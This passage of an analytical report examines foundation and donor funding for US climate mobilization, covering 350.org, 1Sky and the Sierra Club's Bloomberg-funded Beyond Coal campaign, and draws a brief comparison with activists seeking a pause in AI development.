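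The nine foundations gave an average of about $123 million a year from 2008 to 2010, or $187 million on the higher estimate. The environmental groups in Nisbet's survey spent $394 million on climate work in 2009, so the foundations' money would have covered about a third to a half of that even if these groups had received all of it. The true share was smaller because some grants went to universities and other recipients. Large groups could therefore have paid for more organizing out of their own income. The Sierra Club emphasized mobilizing its members more than its peers did, while the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council were better suited to negotiating in Washington. Foundation grants reinforced these preferences but can't fully explain them.

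### Where grants went from 2011 to 2015

Nisbet's 2018 study gives the best measure of whether funders changed their giving after the defeat. It covers 2,502 US grants, worth $556.7 million, that 19 foundations made between 2011 and 2015. Eight of the 19 had belonged to the group behind the 2007 plan. Nisbet added three other major environmental funders and eight with an unusual focus, such as the Wallace Global Fund, which backed campaigns for universities and other institutions to sell their fossil fuel shares. Nisbet sorted each grant by its main purpose, using the foundation's description and the recipient's website.

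Communication, media and mobilization together received $151.5 million, or 27% of the total. Most of it paid for things like public education campaigns, news organizations and media relations. The Alliance for Climate Protection alone received $20 million from the Skoll Global Threats Fund. Four narrower categories cover direct mobilization, activism and organizing:

| Purpose of mobilization grants, 2011–15 | Amount | Share of all grants |
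|---|---|---|
| Climate action in general | $23.3 million | 4.2% |
| Renewable energy | $15.0 million | 2.7% |
| Opposition to fracking for natural gas | $3.7 million | 0.7% |
| Opposition to the fossil fuel industry in general | $1.5 million | 0.3% |
| Total | $43.5 million | 7.8% |

All forms of mobilization together received a share close to the 7% that went to direct action and services in the California grants of 2000, although the two categories don't match exactly. This funding averaged $8.7 million a year over five years, or nearly $12 million in 2024 dollars. Over the same five years, foundations gave $140.3 million to promote renewable energy and efficiency, more than three times the total for mobilization.

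Most of the mobilization money also went to large national organizations. The MacArthur Foundation gave $10 million to the Nature Conservancy, a land conservation charity, to mobilize voters on climate. Hewlett gave $8 million to the Partnership Project, which coordinates the major environmental groups. These two grants made up about 77% of the $23.3 million for climate mobilization. That left roughly $5.3 million, or 1% of all the grant money in the study, for all other mobilization groups, including 350.org.

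Hewlett and the Energy Foundation gave the Partnership Project another $8.3 million for renewable energy campaigns. McKnight gave $3.3 million to Re-AMP, a network of more than 150 Midwestern groups working to close coal plants and pass renewable energy standards. Across all four categories, groups other than the Nature Conservancy and the Partnership Project received about $17 million, or $3.4 million a year.

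The fight against fracking was the main exception to this preference for national groups. The Park Foundation made 42 mobilization grants totaling $1.9 million, mostly to small groups in New York State. The grants averaged about $45,000, roughly enough to pay one organizer for a year.

Foundations gave much more, $69.4 million, to limit fossil fuels through policy and regulation. Of this, $42.2 million went to opposing coal, mostly through the Sierra Club's campaign against coal plants. Another $9.5 million went to the New Venture Fund, an intermediary that passed it on to a network of groups. But foundations designated very little for the causes that brought crowds onto the streets and campuses. Fossil fuel divestment received $1.3 million, and campaigns against Keystone XL, a proposed oil pipeline from Canada that became the movement's most visible target, received $155,000.

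Foundations responded to the critics mainly by asking organizations they already knew to mobilize people. Nisbet reports that 20 recipients received more than half of all the money. The study's own figures, $230.4 million out of $556.7 million, come to 41%, which is still highly concentrated.

### What the count misses

Nisbet's system assigns each grant one main purpose, so its total for mobilization can be too low or too high. The Sierra Club's coal grants appear under fossil fuel policy even if they paid for organizers in towns near power plants. A grant for mobilizing voters counts as mobilization even if the recipient spent it on mailings. The categories also don't separate mobilization from organizing, so they don't show how much money went to training local leaders.

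Nisbet separately lists $13.4 million in grants for engaging religious communities, minority groups, labor unions and young people on climate or renewable energy. Some of this money probably paid for organizing. Under a broader definition that counts all of it, mobilization's share of the total grant money rises from 7.8% to 10%. Grants aimed at young people and college students made up only $3.3 million of the $13.4 million, or 0.6% of the total grant money.

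The records were also incomplete. Nisbet had only two of the five years of data for Bloomberg's foundation and ClimateWorks, and no 2015 data for the Schmidt or Skoll funds. Some years were also missing for the Wallace Global Fund, the main supporter of divestment. The study left out the Sea Change Foundation, the Grantham Foundation and the Rockefeller Family Fund because they published too little about their grants. Nisbet thinks the totals are probably substantial underestimates. The effect on the mobilization share is less clear, because the missing money funded both expert policy work and campaigns against fossil fuels.

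A study of foundations also excludes individual donors. Tom Steyer, a billionaire investor, spent about $150 million over successive elections to mobilize climate voters for Democratic candidates, more than three times the total of all the mobilization grants in the study. But this was campaign money, so a group trying to build local chapters could not have applied for it.

The Nathan Cummings Foundation paid for both of Nisbet's studies. It had also given millions to the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities*. This could be relevant to Nisbet's criticism of funders for neglecting nuclear energy, but it has little obvious connection to the figures on mobilization.

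### Giving since 2016

Donald Trump's election closed off most of the remaining opportunities in federal policy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant makers urged to stay focused on climate change* reported that many national foundations then put more effort into building movements, a shift that had begun after cap and trade failed. In 2018, 29 large foundations pledged $4 billion for climate work over five years. The average of $800 million a year matches the total the consultants had wanted in 2007, without adjusting for inflation.

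Actual giving soon far exceeded that amount. Foundations worldwide gave $1.7 billion to cut emissions in 2019 and $4.8 billion in 2023, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2024* (2024). They gave $6 billion in 2024, according to Menon and Dooley's *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (2026), and early signs suggest that giving held steady or grew in 2025. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individual donors together gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024, which is still only about 2.1% of the world's philanthropy.

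In ClimateWorks' analysis, public engagement received more money from 2019 to 2023 than any other "enabling strategy," an approach that supports work across several sectors, such as electricity and farming. This suggests that foundations now take public support more seriously than they did in 2007, but the ranking doesn't show how much went to organizing. In Nisbet's data, less than a third of the money for communication, media and mobilization paid for direct mobilization of any kind.

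Growth in total giving could have greatly increased funding for mobilization even if foundations' priorities stayed the same. At the 4% to 8% share found in Nisbet's sample, mobilization would have received between $250 million and $470 million of foundation money in 2024. That range is based on worldwide giving, while the sample was American, so it only roughly indicates the scale. The groups that first tried to build a mass climate movement in the United States had started long before this money arrived.

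## 350.org, Step It Up and 1Sky: the first budgets for mass mobilization

One of these groups grew out of a course called "Building the New Climate Movement", which the economist Jon Isham taught to 20 students at Middlebury College in Vermont in January 2005, according to the Addison Independent's *Walk for climate has deep roots at Middlebury College*. Several of the students kept meeting on Sunday nights and began working with Bill McKibben, a scholar-in-residence at the college whose 1989 book *The End of Nature* had introduced many Americans to global warming. Over Labor Day weekend in 2006, the students helped organize a march across Vermont. The march went well enough that they decided to try something national.

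### Step It Up

In January 2007 McKibben and six young Middlebury graduates launched a campaign called Step It Up. Their website asked people to hold local events on 14 April, all demanding that Congress cut US carbon emissions 80% by 2050. McKibben started with no money or staff and thought he would be lucky to get 100 events, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Rallying the masses in support of the Earth* (2007).

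Within about a month, people were planning more than 550 events in 47 states, the Vermont weekly Seven Days reported. The final count was more than 1,400 events, in all 50 states, according to Schlickeisen's *Step It Up campaign leads national demonstration*. Over 1,000 people marched on the National Mall in Washington, and more than 500 turned out in New Orleans. By the organizers' count, more than thirty members of Congress attended a rally.

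The six graduates, all 22 or 23 years old, ran the campaign from an office in Burlington. GOOD, a magazine that profiled them that spring, named them as Phil Aroneanu, Will Bates, May Boeve, Jamie Henn, Jeremy Osborn and Jon Warnow. There were more than 230 events for each organizer. Press reports from the time don't give the cost of the day or say whether any of the six drew a wage. Even at $30,000 a year each, their pay from the launch to the day itself would have totaled only about $50,000, or about $105,000 over the seven months that GOOD reported they had been planning.

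Six people could manage this because volunteer hosts organized the events, using materials from the website. The site listed every event by city and state so people could find one nearby and sign up. Each host chose the place, invited the neighbors and probably paid for the paint and the permit, and none of that work or money appeared in anyone's accounts.

The organizers also spent little to find hosts, because other people had already gathered the audience. Bates told Seven Days that the biggest draw was McKibben's weekly column in Grist, an online environmental magazine with many politically active readers. The Sierra Club and the League of Conservation Voters, which campaigns for environmentalist candidates, sponsored the day, and Greenpeace and many small state groups helped. Step It Up was, as Bates said, "not really an organization", and it started with almost no money, but it had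 a well-known author and the support of groups that had spent decades and many millions of dollars building their membership.

The timing also helped. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* had come out in 2006, Democrats had won both houses of Congress that November, and public concern about climate change was near its peak. *Step it up for global warming* (James, 2007) describes a Vermont resident, Stacey Lee-Dobek, who saw the film in December and told herself she had to do more than change her light bulbs. She searched online for something to do and found Step It Up. Step It Up didn't have to persuade her that the problem was serious or spend anything on recruiting her.

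### Who came

The team, by then working from Manchester, New Hampshire, held a second national day on 3 November 2007. The sociologist Dana Fisher and her researchers surveyed 435 people at ten of the events, in five cities. Fisher's *Who Are Climate Change Activists in America?* (2008) reports the results, which are the best evidence on whether Step It Up recruited new activists or drew people who were already active.

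For the most part it collected them. Most of the participants had joined in climate actions between two and five times in the previous five years, and more than two-thirds had also demonstrated for peace. Their average age was 38, over three-quarters had finished college, and 95% placed themselves left of center. They were also far more active in politics than other Americans:

| In the past year | Step It Up participants | US population |
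|---|---|---|
| Signed a petition | 99% | 35% |
| Contacted an elected official | 89% | 33% |
| Voted in a local election | 65% | 34% |

Fisher sent a follow-up questionnaire to people who gave an email address, and only 43% completed it. The most enthusiastic people were probably the most likely to reply, so the follow-up answers may exaggerate how active the crowd was. But the gaps in the table are too large for this to explain them fully.

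The web was most useful for reaching people who had no friend or group to bring them. About 38% of those surveyed had heard of the day mainly through the internet, compared with under 5% at a large protest against the Republican convention in 2004. *Mobilizing friends and strangers* (Fisher and Boekkooi, 2010) found that people who heard through the internet or other media were much more likely to come alone than those who heard through people they knew. However, someone who arrives alone and knows nobody there may well not come back.

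McKibben told Seven Days that there had been "all the pieces here for a movement, but not the actual movement". The survey largely supports this. Thousands of people were already willing to act on climate change and experienced at it. They lacked a date and a common demand, which a small team could supply for very little money.

This reserve seems to have had limits, since asking the same public again by the same method brought a smaller response in November. There were 481 events, about a third of April's total, although the organizers now had experience and a known name. The ten events in Fisher's survey, which included the main rallies in New York, Washington and Chicago, drew about 840 people in total. At that average, all 481 events would have drawn about 40,000 people, and the actual number was probably lower. Early November may have been a worse date, and some April hosts may have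 felt they had done their part. Step It Up also had no staff to organize the people it mobilized.

### 350.org's first money

In 2008 McKibben and seven people from Middlebury started 350.org. They named it after 350 parts per million, the level of atmospheric carbon dioxide that James Hansen had proposed as the safe maximum. They used the Step It Up method again, this time worldwide and aimed at the UN climate summit in Copenhagen in December 2009. In October 2009 they held an International Day of Climate Action, with more than 5,000 demonstrations in 181 countries, according to Middlebury College.

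*Climate Shift*, which draws on tax returns and annual reports, lists 350.org's 2009 income as $1,661,440 and its program spending as $1,378,371 (about $2 million in 2024 dollars). Attributing all of that program spending to the single day of demonstrations gives roughly $275 per demonstration. This figure is approximate because 350.org may already have been using the October-to-September financial year it used later, which would put the preparations and the day itself in different financial years.

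The Rockefeller Brothers Fund was among the first donors. The Washington Times (2014) quoted a 2011 interview in which McKibben said the fund "gave us some money right when we were starting out", but he didn't give the amount. Northrop and Bailey list 350.org among the fund's youth grantees, along with the Energy Action Coalition, a network of student groups. They valued young people partly because inheriting the planet gave them moral weight. The average grant in the fund's sustainable development program rose from $81,000 in 2005 to $125,000 in 2010. If 350.org's grant was typical, it covered less than a tenth of the group's program spending in 2009, though it would have paid for two or three young organizers.

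The Schumann Media Center, a foundation, was also funding 350.org by 2012, and McKibben's title at Middlebury is Schumann Distinguished Scholar. A college post helps a new group by giving its founder an income that the group doesn't have to provide.

The early grants mainly added continuity to the Step It Up model. A team that had come together for one spring could now work all year and in other countries. In this case, it is fairly clear that the 1,400 events came first, on almost no money, and the first million dollars followed.

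### 1Sky, the better-funded campaign

1Sky's founders, by contrast, conceived it in April 2007 as a single campaign through which environmental, religious, student, labor and business groups could press Congress for a strong climate law. They wanted emissions at least 25% below 1990 levels by 2020 and 80% below by 2050, five million new jobs, and no more conventional coal plants. One founding member hoped the campaign would be "a giant megaphone", according to *Funders Challenge Climate Change* (2008), an issue of the Environmental Grantmakers Association's EGA Journal.

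Foundations were involved in 1Sky from the beginning. Its board president, Betsy Taylor, was a foundation trustee and a co-founder of the grantmakers' association, and the Rockefeller Family Fund was its fiscal sponsor. By spring 2008 the campaign had raised $2 million, mainly from foundations in the association. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund had given $1 million, about half the total.

1Sky presented its program in November 2007 at Power Shift, a student climate conference near Washington. One attendee estimated that about 5,000 students came, and Middlebury sent the largest delegation from outside the area, according to The Middlebury Campus' *Students aid D.C. green lobby* (2007). McKibben and Taylor gave keynote speeches. The two campaigns drew on the same student network from the start.

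1Sky spent $2.6 million in 2008, its first full year, according to Innovation Patterns' *We all gotta serve somebody* (2013), a hostile blog post that cites tax returns. Of that, $2.2 million went on payroll, which here includes $1.2 million for consultants. The campaign director, Gillian Caldwell, a lawyer, earned $203,620 in 2009. A new group that hires experienced professionals in Washington will have costs like these, but they are much higher than the costs of employing half a dozen recent graduates in a Burlington office.

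| 2009 | 1Sky | 350.org |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $3,425,549 | $1,661,440 |
| Program spending | $2,437,179 | $1,378,371 |
| Main target | Federal climate law | International climate treaty |
| Method | Coalition of existing groups, field staff and lobbying | Days of action run by volunteer hosts |

1Sky had about twice the income of 350.org and spent about 77% more on its programs, according to figures in *Climate Shift*. Both groups were 501(c)(3) charities, and both were far smaller than Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection.

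1Sky was trying to win votes in Congress, so it would be unfair to judge it by the number of its demonstrations. Judged by votes, it failed, as did every other group behind the bill. Northrop and Bailey, whose own fund had paid for its launch, judged that 1Sky had united the various constituencies "in some respects". They thought the difficulty was that each member group was trying to build up its own organization while also formally coordinating with the others. 350.org asked much less of its partners. A church or a student club could hold one event in October and keep full control of its own plans for the rest of the year.

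### The 2011 merger

The two groups announced their merger in April 2011, as Mountainfilm's *350.org and 1Sky Form One Mass Climate Movement* (2011) reported. They said they could do more together than apart, but the likelier reason for the timing is that the Senate had dropped the climate bill nine months earlier. Northrop and Bailey wrote in November 2010 that there was no chance of federal climate policy in 2010 or 2011, and that many experts expected no new opportunity for several years. That left 1Sky without the purpose it had raised its money for. 350.org's aim didn't depend on a particular bill, and 1Sky's people knew American politics.

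The new organization kept the 350.org name. Boeve, one of the six Step It Up organizers, became executive director, and McKibben chaired the board. Based on 2009 figures, 350.org had absorbed a group with twice its income. Its leaders stopped trying to compete on money. In the announcement, Boeve, Butler and colleagues wrote that "this movement will never have the money of the fossil fuel industry" and proposed people power as "a different currency".

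The merger makes 350.org's growth look faster than it was. In 2009, 350.org and 1Sky had a combined income of $5.1 million. Siviq's *350Org*, a database of tax returns, places the merged organization among nonprofits of $5 million to $10 million for October 2012 to September 2013. That is at least roughly threefold 350.org's own $1.7 million in 2009, but much of the rise could have come from adding 1Sky.

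350.org's work changed more clearly than its budget did. It continued its annual days of action, with a Global Work Party in 2010, Moving Planet in 2011 and Climate Impacts Day in 2012, but it also began to take on particular opponents, including the Keystone XL pipeline. As part of that campaign, it brought 3,500 people to the White House on 18 November 2012 after only ten days' preparation, according to 350.org's *2012 Annual Report* (2013). That month McKibben also toured 22 US cities to launch a campaign for fossil fuel divestment by colleges, churches and cities. By the time the report came out, there were divestment campaigns on more than 340 campuses and in 100 US cities.

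According to the same report, the staff planned only three to six months ahead until July 2012. They then adopted their first three-year plan, which put more weight on organizing and on developing leaders. The group was by then four years old, and it had become very good at gathering crowds before it had a long-term plan for what to do with them. The divestment campaign was its first large attempt to keep those people involved, since a campus group with a board of trustees to persuade has a reason to keep meeting.

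### Whose movement was it?

Critics on both the right and the left have argued that foundation money makes 350.org's grassroots image misleading. Vivian Krause, the best-known critic on the right, wrote in Canada's Financial Post that 350.org had "the look and feel of an amateur, grassroots operation" but was a multimillion-dollar campaign whose staff earned six-figure salaries. Oil Sands Fact Check, which receives money from fossil fuel companies, accused the group of hypocrisy for taking Rockefeller money, since the family fortune came from Standard Oil.

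Some of this criticism confuses 350.org with 1Sky, which was a separate group until 2011. McKibben has said that he started 350.org with seven students and almost no money, and the Innovation Patterns post tries to refute him with 1Sky's spending and the salary of 1Sky's director. Boeve earned a little under $100,000 as head of the merged organization in the late 2010s, according to Resilience, an environmental website that admires the group. The critics are still partly right, because "almost no money" describes Step It Up well and may describe 350.org's first months, but not 350.org in 2009, when it spent $1.4 million.

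Critics on the left were more concerned with who controlled the groups than with salaries. In *350.org/1Sky* (2011), the activist Lorna Salzman called the merger no surprise and accused 350.org of giving up grassroots resistance to win favor with corporations. The Art of Annihilation (2011), a radical blog, cited the Rockefeller Family Fund's annual report as proof that 1Sky was a Rockefeller creation. This is close to the truth for 1Sky, given who supplied its seed funding and legal home. It fits 350.org much less well, because its team had already run Step It Up without a large grant.

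McKibben responded by calling the Rockefeller fund "a great ally in this fight", though The Washington Times noted that he seemed reluctant to name his funders. The group's later move toward confrontation with the oil industry is a better reply to Salzman. That move came in the years after the merger, through the Keystone XL and divestment campaigns, which the large foundations in Nisbet's study barely funded.

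The funders may still have had some influence. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund had supported campaigns against Canadian tar sands, the source of Keystone's oil, since 2007, several years before 350.org took up the pipeline. Its grants may have drawn the group toward that target, or the two may simply have agreed. 350.org seems to have influenced the fund on divestment. The group launched its divestment campaign in 2012, and in September 2014 the $860 million fund announced that it would sell its fossil fuel investments.

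A wide base of donors also gave the group some protection. In the year to September 2012, it had support from thousands of individuals and from 50 foundations and similar donors, including both Rockefeller funds, the Grantham Foundation, the Oak Foundation, the Park Foundation and the Wallace Global Fund. Vermont Business Magazine's *Bill McKibben* later reported that much of a $10 million budget came from the "Rockefeller Family Foundation", but neither Rockefeller fund on 350.org's list has that name. The list doesn't show how much each donor gave, so one or two of the 50 could still have given far more than the rest.

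### From eight people to an international organization

By the time of that article, 350.org employed about 100 people worldwide, and by early 2019 it had more than 150 staff. Its income grew about eightfold between 2009 and 2016, though only the 2016 figure includes 1Sky's share.

| Year | Income | Spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $1.7 million | $1.4 million (programs only) | *Climate Shift* |
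| 2016 | $13.7 million | not given | Resilience |
| 2022 | $21.5 million | $19.1 million | Endaoment's *350 Org* |
| 2024 or 2025 | $19.5 million | $22.8 million | Impala's *350ORG* |

The last row has two possible dates because Impala assigns the figures to 2024, while Kindora's *350 ORG*, which uses the same tax filings, assigns them to 2025. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, and all of them are for the 501(c)(3), not the group's separate 501(c)(4), which ProPublica covers in *350 Org Action Fund*.

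350.org now seems to depend little on any single donor. Its largest foundation grant between 2023 and 2025 was $2.5 million from the Freedom Together Foundation, according to Grantable's *350org*. That is about 13% of its latest annual income. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund's share at 1Sky's launch was nearly four times as high.

350.org's finances declined despite its many donors. In its latest accounts, the group spent $3.3 million more than it received, and its net assets were $9.7 million, down from $15.2 million in 2022. The money it already had could keep it operating for about five months, down from almost ten. The real figure may be lower, since some of those assets may be unpaid pledges or money reserved for one project. Reports of cuts to 350.org's US programs in 2025 and 2026 are consistent with these accounts. But the totals cover work on several continents, so they don't show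 how much of the loss fell on the American campaigns with which the group began.

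## Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Sierra Club's Beyond Coal campaign

In July 2011, soon after the 2010 defeat, Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York City, pledged $50 million to Beyond Coal, the Sierra Club's campaign to close coal-fired power plants. That was more than the $43.5 million Nisbet found in direct mobilization grants from 19 foundations from 2011 to 2015. Bloomberg's money paid for lawyers and analysts as well as organizers, so only part of it is comparable.

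### From three people to a hundred

The campaign began in 2002 with three people, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies, which covers both Bloomberg's foundation and his personal giving. Power companies were then proposing about 150 new coal plants, with the Bush administration's encouragement. Michael Brune, the Club's executive director, recalled in the Sierra Club's *The Coal Stops Here* (2011) that its staff and volunteers doubted they could fight every plant, so they picked two and won. They used what they had learned to train people for a couple of dozen more fights. But new proposals kept appearing in other towns, and the Club made coal a national priority.

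By July 2011 the campaign had 100 full-time staff in 15 states and said it had stopped 153 proposed plants. It had some luck, because utilities cut their forecasts of electricity demand after the 2008 financial crisis and struggled to justify building anything, as the journalist Grunwald notes in *Can the war on coal still be won?* The campaign then turned to closing existing plants.

The Sierra Club also had a large donor before Bloomberg, though few members knew. Brune later disclosed in the Sierra Club's *Clean Energy* that between 2007 and 2010 the club had taken over $26 million from subsidiaries of Chesapeake Energy, a major natural gas producer, and from people connected with the company. Most of the money came from Chesapeake's chief executive, Aubrey McClendon, and helped pay for Beyond Coal, according to a TIME report excerpted by SEJ (2012), a journalists' society. Gas companies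 stood to gain customers when coal plants closed.

Brune learned of the gifts after taking over in 2010, and the board soon ended them and rewrote its gift policy. The Club says it turned down another $30 million. "We cannot accept money from an industry we need to change," Brune wrote. But the Club kept quiet about the gifts until TIME reported them in February 2012. Corporate Crime Reporter, a newsletter that had been pursuing the same story, accused the Club of having tried to mislead members about the money only days earlier.

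The news hurt most where members were fighting fracking, the drilling method behind the gas boom. Lisa Wright, an executive committee member of a chapter in upstate New York, had wanted the Club to oppose fracking outright. She quit in May 2011 because it preferred regulation, according to CounterPunch (2012). Other activists said in the Sierra Club's *Fracking* (2012) that national board members had told them the country needed gas as a "bridge fuel."

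The gifts may have made the campaign more tolerant of gas, but it also had its own reasons to be. In 2015, five years after the gifts stopped, a Beyond Coal lawyer still did not object when an Oklahoma utility proposed converting a coal boiler to gas. She also met privately with a gas industry group that shared most of her aims in the case. The campaign now opposes new gas plants too.

### What the $50 million bought

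Bloomberg's first grant was $50 million over four years, a third of the campaign's projected $150 million budget. It averaged $12.5 million a year, or about $17 million in 2024 dollars. The announcement named only the Sierra Club as recipient. The Club is a 501(c)(4) with a separate 501(c)(3) foundation, so it isn't clear which of the two received the money.

The plan was to double the full-time staff to 200, expand from 15 states to 45, and raise the number of members and supporters from 1.4 million to 2.4 million. By April 2015 the campaign had reached 45 states and the Club had 2.4 million members and supporters. Inside Climate News' *Bloomberg Pours $30 Million More Into Fighting Coal* reports that the grant had allowed the campaign to add 180 staff, well above the planned 100. The budget seems to have been somewhat lower than projected. Bruce Nilles, a campaign director, later told High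 Country News that it was $30 million a year.

The announcement did not break down the new staff into organizers, lawyers and analysts, and Grist reported only that they would range from lawyers to social networking experts. The campaign's output suggests substantial legal work and organizing. According to the Sierra Club's *Beyond Coal Annual Report 2013* (2013), its lawyers had started more than 300 legal actions against the coal industry since 2010, and 154,000 activists had taken part in person. In fall 2013, the Club brought 1,130 people to federal hearings on carbon limits. A volunteer, Verena Owen, helped lead the national campaign, which is a sign of organizing in Han's sense, not just mobilization.

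In *Bloomberg doubles down*, Mary Anne Hitt, another campaign director, called the local volunteer campaigns led by pastors, doctors, parents and city council members "the deciding factor". Grunwald, who spent a month inside the campaign in 2015, mostly saw lawyers arguing about electricity prices. Both accounts could be right, since hearings need expert witnesses and elected officials need to know that voters are watching.

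### How a plant closes

Pressure on a plant usually started locally. In Omaha, Nebraska, Sierra Club staff attended every monthly board meeting of the public power district for a year and a half. They delivered more than 900 petitions to phase out coal at the North Omaha plant and ran radio advertisements comparing Nebraska's wind power with that of its football rivals' states. By the end of 2013, the campaign had helped persuade the utility to buy a large amount of wind power, but not yet to close the plant.

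Lawsuits could push utilities to close coal boilers. The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue polluters after giving them notice, and a court can order a utility to install expensive pollution controls, so closing an old boiler is sometimes cheaper. In 2012 the Sierra Club notified MidAmerican Energy, an Iowa utility, that three of its plants were emitting more than their permits allowed. In a January 2013 settlement, MidAmerican agreed to phase out coal at seven boilers, clean up two others and build a solar installation at the state fairgrounds.

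The campaign's third route was the state utility commissions, which the Energy Foundation's grantees had worked on since the 1990s. In 2015 Oklahoma Gas & Electric asked for the largest rate increase in the state's history, partly to upgrade an inefficient coal plant. Kristin Henry, a Sierra Club lawyer, cross-examined one of its executives and never mentioned the climate. The executive conceded that coal from Wyoming cost the utility more than local wind power. He also admitted that the utility had assumed in its forecast that there would be no new coal regulations for 30 years, although the federal government was finalizing four that year. Lawyers for Walmart and the state's hospitals made the same arguments, because their clients would have had to pay the higher rates.

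The commission rejected the upgrade, but the state's attorney general appealed, and the commission reversed itself under heavy political pressure. Henry won in the Oklahoma Supreme Court in 2018, but it made no difference because the utility had already gone ahead with the work. The commission eventually let the utility charge customers for the upgrade.

### Later grants and the cost per plant

Bloomberg renewed the grant in 2015 and again in 2017, when the money also went to other groups, including Earthjustice and the Energy Foundation. In 2019 he merged the work into Beyond Carbon, a broader program that also opposes gas plants, promotes state clean energy laws and helps elect candidates.

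| Date | New commitment | Coal plants closed or due to close |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | $50 million over four years | Nearly 10% of the fleet |
| April 2015 | $30 million over three years | 187 |
| October 2017 | $64 million, shared with other groups | 259 |
| June 2019 | $500 million for Beyond Carbon | 289 of 530 |
| 2023 | $500 million more for Beyond Carbon | 372 of 530 |

The amounts come from the donor and the recipient. Bloomberg Philanthropies is the source for 2015, and the Sierra Club (2017) is the source for the third round. The Beyond Carbon amounts come from two Bloomberg Philanthropies announcements, *Michael Bloomberg Launches Beyond Carbon, the Largest-Ever Coordinated Campaign Against Climate Change* and *Michael R. Bloomberg Doubles Down with Additional $500M*. The first three rounds total $144 million, though some accounts give $174 million. The extra $30 million equals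 the matching money that Bloomberg set out to raise from Hewlett, MacArthur and other funders in 2015, so the higher total may include that money as his.

Dividing the projected four-year budget of $150 million by the 187 plants gives about $800,000 per plant, of which Bloomberg paid about $270,000. This understates the cost per plant because the count of 187 starts in 2010, before the grant. If the nearly 10% of the fleet counted before the grant was roughly 50 plants, the other 137 were added afterward, at about $1.1 million each. The budget also paid for other work, such as fighting coal export terminals. A cost per plant can't be calculated for Beyond Carbon because it has many aims besides closing coal plants.

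The campaign's count of coal plant retirements grew more slowly even with more money, by about 35 plants a year up to April 2015 and about 20 a year between 2019 and 2023. The campaign had targeted the weakest plants first, so the later ones were probably harder to close.

The count also includes planned closures that owners can cancel. It now stands at 390 plants, with 140 still active, according to the Sierra Club's *Beyond Coal*. At the start of 2025, utilities planned to close 8.5 gigawatts of coal capacity that year, but they closed only 2.6 gigawatts, the least since 2010. The US Energy Information Administration's *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025 was the least* (2026) attributes part of the shortfall to emergency orders from the Trump administration that kept several plants available.

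### What closed the plants

A cost per plant means little if the plants would have closed anyway. Bloomberg claimed in 2023 that his philanthropy had "helped retire" more than 70% of US coal plants. That figure counts every closure since 2010, regardless of cause. The average plant was old, fracking had made gas cheap, and new federal rules required expensive equipment.

*Kicking Ash* (Drake and York, 2021) is the study most favorable to the campaign. It followed US coal units (a plant often has several) from 2008 to 2016, during which 348 closed or switched to gas. In their model, Beyond Coal had the largest estimated effect per unit, bringing closure forward by an average of 24.4 months. A federal rule on cross-state pollution brought it forward by about 21 months but affected many more units, so it had the largest effect overall, as Drake and York explained in The Conversation.

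If the campaign brought every counted plant's closure forward by two years, it paid roughly $400,000 to $550,000 for each year of earlier closure. That is perhaps implausibly cheap, because Davis, Holladay and Sims (2020), in *Coal-Fired Power Plant Retirements in the U.S.*, estimated that a carbon tax of $51 a ton would also bring closures forward by only about two years. The campaign chose its targets partly because they were weak, so unless the model accounts for everything that made a plant weak, its estimate of the campaign's effect will include some of the effect of that weakness.

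Drake and York found that steadier gas prices sped up closures, but they found no effect from the level of gas prices. This is hard to reconcile with *The Effects of Fuel Prices, Environmental Regulations, and Other Factors* (Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock, 2018), which attributed 92% of the fall in US coal production from 2008 to 2016 to cheap gas and 6% to federal rules. The first study measured closures and the second measured production, and a plant can burn much less coal for years before its owner closes it. But a plant that runs less also earns less, so cheap gas probably had some influence on closures. The industry analysts Storrow interviewed for *How much credit can Beyond Coal claim for plant closures?* (2019) thought gas had mattered more than the activists.

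Leah Stokes, a political scientist who also spoke to Storrow, gave gas and federal rules a large role but thought activists had been critical in states whose regulators tended to protect coal. In *Beyond coal*, Schifeling, Lyon and Vasi (2026) give some support to the idea that local conditions decided how much the campaign achieved. They used local news coverage to measure the campaign's pressure on utilities from 2008 to 2015, and found that pressure sped up closures, though less at for-profit utilities than at public and cooperative ones. For-profit utilities were more likely to close plants when the activists were aligned with consumer advocates. According to the Translational Research Center's summary of the study, also titled *Beyond coal* (2026), threats to local jobs delayed closures. News coverage is an imperfect measure of pressure because reporters may write more about a plant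 already in trouble.

Most likely, gas prices, federal rules and age made most of these plants vulnerable, and the campaign brought many closures forward, probably by less than two years on average. The campaign may also deserve a little credit for the rules, since its supporters sent 840,000 comments in favor of federal carbon limits for new plants.

### Would a pause attract the same kind of donor?

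According to Grunwald, Bloomberg had thought of the Sierra Club as a group of shrill radicals, and he insisted on a businesslike, analytical approach. Coal plants suited that approach well because there were about 530 of them, each closure was a gain in itself, and an analyst could estimate the deaths and emissions it prevented. Closing them also didn't require Congress to act. The Club had 1.4 million members and supporters and nine years of experience in the same kind of fight, so Bloomberg was paying to expand something that already worked.

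Activists seeking an AI pause have much less to count. A group can report how many chapters it has or how many legislators have signed a statement, but these numbers measure support for a pause, not progress in slowing AI. Partial success would also achieve less. Drake and York estimated that surviving coal plants replaced 40% of the electricity that the closed ones had produced, which still left a large cut in emissions. If one AI company stopped training more powerful models and its rivals carried on, the danger that worries pause activists might hardly shrink.

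The pause groups are also new, so donors have to judge them on a short record. They could avoid this problem by persuading an established union or church to call for a pause, much as the first coal campaigners worked inside the Sierra Club, which was more than a century old. Matching the coal campaign's support from businesses like Walmart would be harder. Those businesses wanted cheaper electricity and could get it from sources other than coal, whereas many large companies expect AI to save them money, and a pause offers them no cheaper substitute.

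Beyond Coal's quiet methods probably helped too. *Negotiating with Environmental Activists in the Shadow of Regulation*, a study of utility rate reviews, found that companies were more likely to reach agreements with groups that had protested less in the recent past. A donor who wanted to fund a similar campaign on AI would probably prefer a narrower demand than a pause, such as conditions on data center permits, which local officials can grant or refuse one at a time.

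## Organizer-training institutes and the groups they launched

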